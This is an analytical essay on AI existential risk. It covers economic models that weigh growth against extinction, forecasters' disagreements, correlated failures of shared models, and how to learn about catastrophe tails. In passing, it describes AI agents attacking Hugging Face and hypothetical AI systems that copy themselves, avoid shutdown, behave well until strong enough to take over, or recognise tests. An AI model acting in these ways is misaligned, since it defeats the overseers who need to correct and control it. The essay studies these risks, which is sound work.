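Bostrom (2003) had instead concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of over 10 million years. That calculation counted everyone who might ever live, whereas the 2026 analysis counts only people who already exist. Bostrom stresses that the 2026 analysis leaves out other important factors. Häggström nonetheless calls its accelerationism abhorrent in *Full speed ahead*.

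Few people would accept one implication of the 97% result, which is that a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Someone who rejects the certain killing needs a reason to accept the gamble. The calculation does show that people would die because of a delay, and a complete argument for a pause has to take those deaths into account.

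### Growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, weighs the same trade-off with money included. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate *g* and carries a probability *δ* of killing everyone. Society does best to continue until

v(c) = g/δ

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* is roughly 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to live for and less need of another purchase. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk each year, *g*/*δ* is 10, so society should keep going until *v* has risen from 6 to 10.

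How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1, *v* rises with the logarithm of consumption, so it reaches 10 only when people are 55 times richer. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction by then is 33%. When γ is 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when people are 57% richer, so society should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk taken is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, *g*/*δ* is only 5, and society should stop immediately for either value of γ.

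Jones calls these yearly risks "completely made up". His second model avoids using them by calculating the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking for a given benefit.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

*Largest one-off extinction risk worth accepting in Jones's second model.*

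When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a person's life. Even infinite wealth then adds little, so a fat upper tail in wealth cannot justify much risk. Longer life can justify more, because the risk and the benefit are both changes in the chance of dying. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200, and many people would take a considerable risk for that. Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but raises it above 90% if AI also halves the death rate.

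Someone who accepts a 25% risk of extinction on these grounds is therefore relying on the medical gains, and needs to believe that only the dangerous kind of AI can deliver them. If narrower tools could safely achieve half of those gains, the dangerous kind would add much less benefit to justify the risk. Jones also acknowledges that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to 10% of the population dying, and that many people consider extinction worse. The model leaves out the option of waiting until the risk has fallen.

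Reducing the risk may be worth a great deal even to someone who wants to go ahead with AGI. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per head. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that if the risk over the next decade is 1% and spending can remove up to half of it, the United States should spend 15.8% of its output each year on reducing it. For comparison, Americans gave up about 4% of output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%. Across millions of simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, but it was zero in a third of them. It is also zero if the risk is 0.1% and the other assumptions stay the same, so a government has to choose a risk forecast before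 it can use the model.

### Three beliefs about the tails

Some people expect a narrow, mild distribution of outcomes, in which AI causes accidents and crimes, perhaps serious ones, that institutions will contain. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this view, although they decline to assign probabilities to the tails. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a narrow distribution of terrible outcomes. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they regard doom as almost certain if anyone creates superintelligence, according to Bostrom, and they call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. A wide distribution assigns substantial probability to both disaster and success.

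If a safety programme cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth, someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would expect it to remove a hundredth of a percentage point. Someone who puts the risk at 20% would expect it to remove two points, which would be worth an enormous sum on Jones's figures. Someone who puts the risk at 95% would expect it to remove nine and a half points, but the remaining risk would be more than 85%, so they could welcome the programme and still think the only sensible policy is not to build the system.

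Two people can also give the same risk estimate for different reasons. One might put the risk at 20% because the outcome depends on luck that no research could predict. Another might think that alignment is either easy, with a 1% risk, or hard, with a 39% risk, and have no idea which. If both had to decide today, they should make the same decision, but the second person has good reason to wait for research that could show how hard alignment is. If the most they would accept is the 29% in Jones's table, they should go ahead if alignment turns out to be easy and stop if it turns out to be hard. Without that research, they might go ahead when the risk is 39%.

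### Forecasters who could not persuade each other

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to find out why careful people disagree so much about these risks. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The concerned participants were specialists in the field, recommended by staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the effective altruism community. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31.

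A group of sceptics and a group concerned about AI risk forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to growing attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap of about 20 percentage points.

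The forecasters' best question for narrowing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Sceptics said they would respond more to demonstrations of dangerous behaviour than to theoretical arguments. The Hugging Face attack is such a demonstration, but it involved no clear attempt to gain lasting power, so a sceptic could reasonably raise their forecast and still be far below 20%.

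The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned group gave a median of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, to a broader set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The gap was smaller partly because the definition was broader and partly because the groups disagreed about the speed of change, which matters less over a longer period. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would surpass people at most economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, but the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

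These groups were small, and the organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the gap does not measure how divided experts are in general. Jones reports that a broader survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues gave a median risk of 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

| Forecaster | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 0.12% |
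| Concerned group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 20% |
| AI researchers, late 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI | Varied with the question | 5% or 10% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Within a year | About 10% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Extinction | If anyone builds superintelligence | Almost certain |

People could survive a takeover, and Yudkowsky and Soares's forecast assumes that somebody builds the system. But the two groups in the study answered the same question, with the same definition, and their answers still differed by a factor of about 170. Averaging them would give about 10%, which neither group believed.

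### When nobody knows the probability

Such disagreement leaves the probability of disaster unknown, which is no reason to treat it as zero. Some people nevertheless conclude that there is no need to worry because nobody can predict what AI will do, a mistake critics call the safe uncertainty fallacy. A doctor who knew nothing about a new drug's side effects would not prescribe it to everyone just because any prediction of harm was speculative.

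Uncertainty about the size of a risk often raises the average risk. Suppose someone thinks the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The average is 2.8%, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% figure. They are three-quarters sure that the risk is 1% or less, but they still have good reason to act. To get the average below 0.1%, they would have to be at least 99% sure that the highest figure was wrong.

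The opposite error is to base every decision on the possibility of catastrophe, however improbable. Butterick argues in *Domination* that catastrophe would be so bad that it outweighs any benefit "no matter how small the probability of AI catastrophe". He notes that AI's supporters can similarly argue that its benefits would be so vast that slowing it for any reason is immoral. If both arguments are valid, they cancel out. Anyone can also invent other remote possibilities, such as a pause that leads to a permanent dictatorship, and claim that they are decisive too.

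Putting a finite value on survival avoids both errors. At $10 million a life, removing a 1% chance of extinction is worth $100,000 to each American, counting only their own life. Removing a chance of one in ten billion is worth a tenth of a cent. Counting future generations would raise both figures but wouldn't make them equal. A policy should be judged by how much it would change the probability and what it would cost. Chappell defended a 1% chance within a decade, which is large enough to matter on any of these valuations, so the objection to betting on tiny probabilities doesn't apply to it.

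### How shared models fatten the tail

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an AI system with a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals fail in a typical year, and the chance of 30 or more failing is about one in five million. If all of them use the same model and a single hidden flaw causes every failure, the average is still ten a year, but no hospital fails in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 fail together in the other year. Testing one hospital at a time would not distinguish the two cases.

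The harm also grows faster than the number of failures. If ten hospitals fail, others can take their patients, lend staff and work out what went wrong, but if every hospital fails, the patients have nowhere to go. In the calculation about many developers, a shared flaw lowered the chance of at least one disaster. But it also makes the disasters that do happen larger, which is worse overall if society can recover from ten small disasters but not from one enormous one.

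Failures can also spread from one system to another. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, small faults can combine into a catastrophe even when each part appears to work as intended. Chin's example is a highly optimised global supply chain, where a minor disruption could bring down the whole system.

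In a simple model of cascading failures, each failure causes *R* further failures on average. If *R* is below 1, a single initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) failures in total, which is two when *R* is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. When *R* reaches 1, the sizes of the cascades follow a power law with an exponent of one half, and the average size would be infinite if there were infinitely many systems. Companies that connect their AI agents more closely could raise *R* without noticing, because most cascades stay small even when *R* is close to 1.

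The agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved alike, but nobody knows how much of this came from their shared models and how much from the messages they exchanged. Using models from different developers would help only if the models had different flaws, and they may share flaws if the developers train on similar data or distil one another's models. Manual backups and automatic cut-offs between systems are more dependable because they work even when every model has the same flaw.

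### Learning about a disaster that nobody could survive

Nobody would survive human extinction to record it, so our records would contain no extinctions whether past risks had been high or low. A run of safe years is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If AI had carried a 53% risk of global catastrophe in each of the four years since ChatGPT's release, we would still have had a 5% chance of getting through all four. The AI systems of those years were also weaker than the ones people now worry about.

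Smaller accidents can help estimate the risk of large ones if both have similar causes. Investigators could record the size of every serious incident and estimate the exponent of the tail. With 25 incidents and a true exponent of 1.2, the standard error would be about 0.24, too large to tell whether the exponent was above or below 1. Distinguishing 1.2 from 1 with reasonable confidence would take around 144 incidents. The exponent may also change further out in the tail. Nordhaus estimated it at 4.2 for all large falls in national output but only 2.4 for falls of more than 70%, with a wide margin of error, so the most extreme losses were more common than one would expect from the moderate ones.

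We can sometimes put an upper limit on the probability of a disaster without living through it, if we understand its cause well enough. Weitzman worried less about asteroids than about climate change because astronomers know something about asteroids' orbits and how often they have hit the Earth. He was fairly relaxed about modified crops spreading in the wild because countless genetic combinations have already arisen in nature and very few have survived natural selection. AI has no comparable historical record and no equivalent of natural selection, so researchers have to study the steps that would lead to disaster.

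Researchers could measure how correlated AI failures are by giving the same misleading instructions to models from every major developer and counting how often the models fail together. If failures in one model barely predicted failures in another, a shared flaw would be a less likely source of the probability concentrated at the maximum loss. Hospitals and power companies could switch off their AI systems for a day to see whether staff could cope, which would test recovery as well as failure. Takeover is harder to test because a system might behave well until it was strong enough to win. The most informative experiments would give a contained system what looked like a real chance to gain lasting control. If the system took the chance, that would be strong evidence for a fat lower tail; if it declined, that would be weaker evidence against one, because the system might have recognised the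 test.
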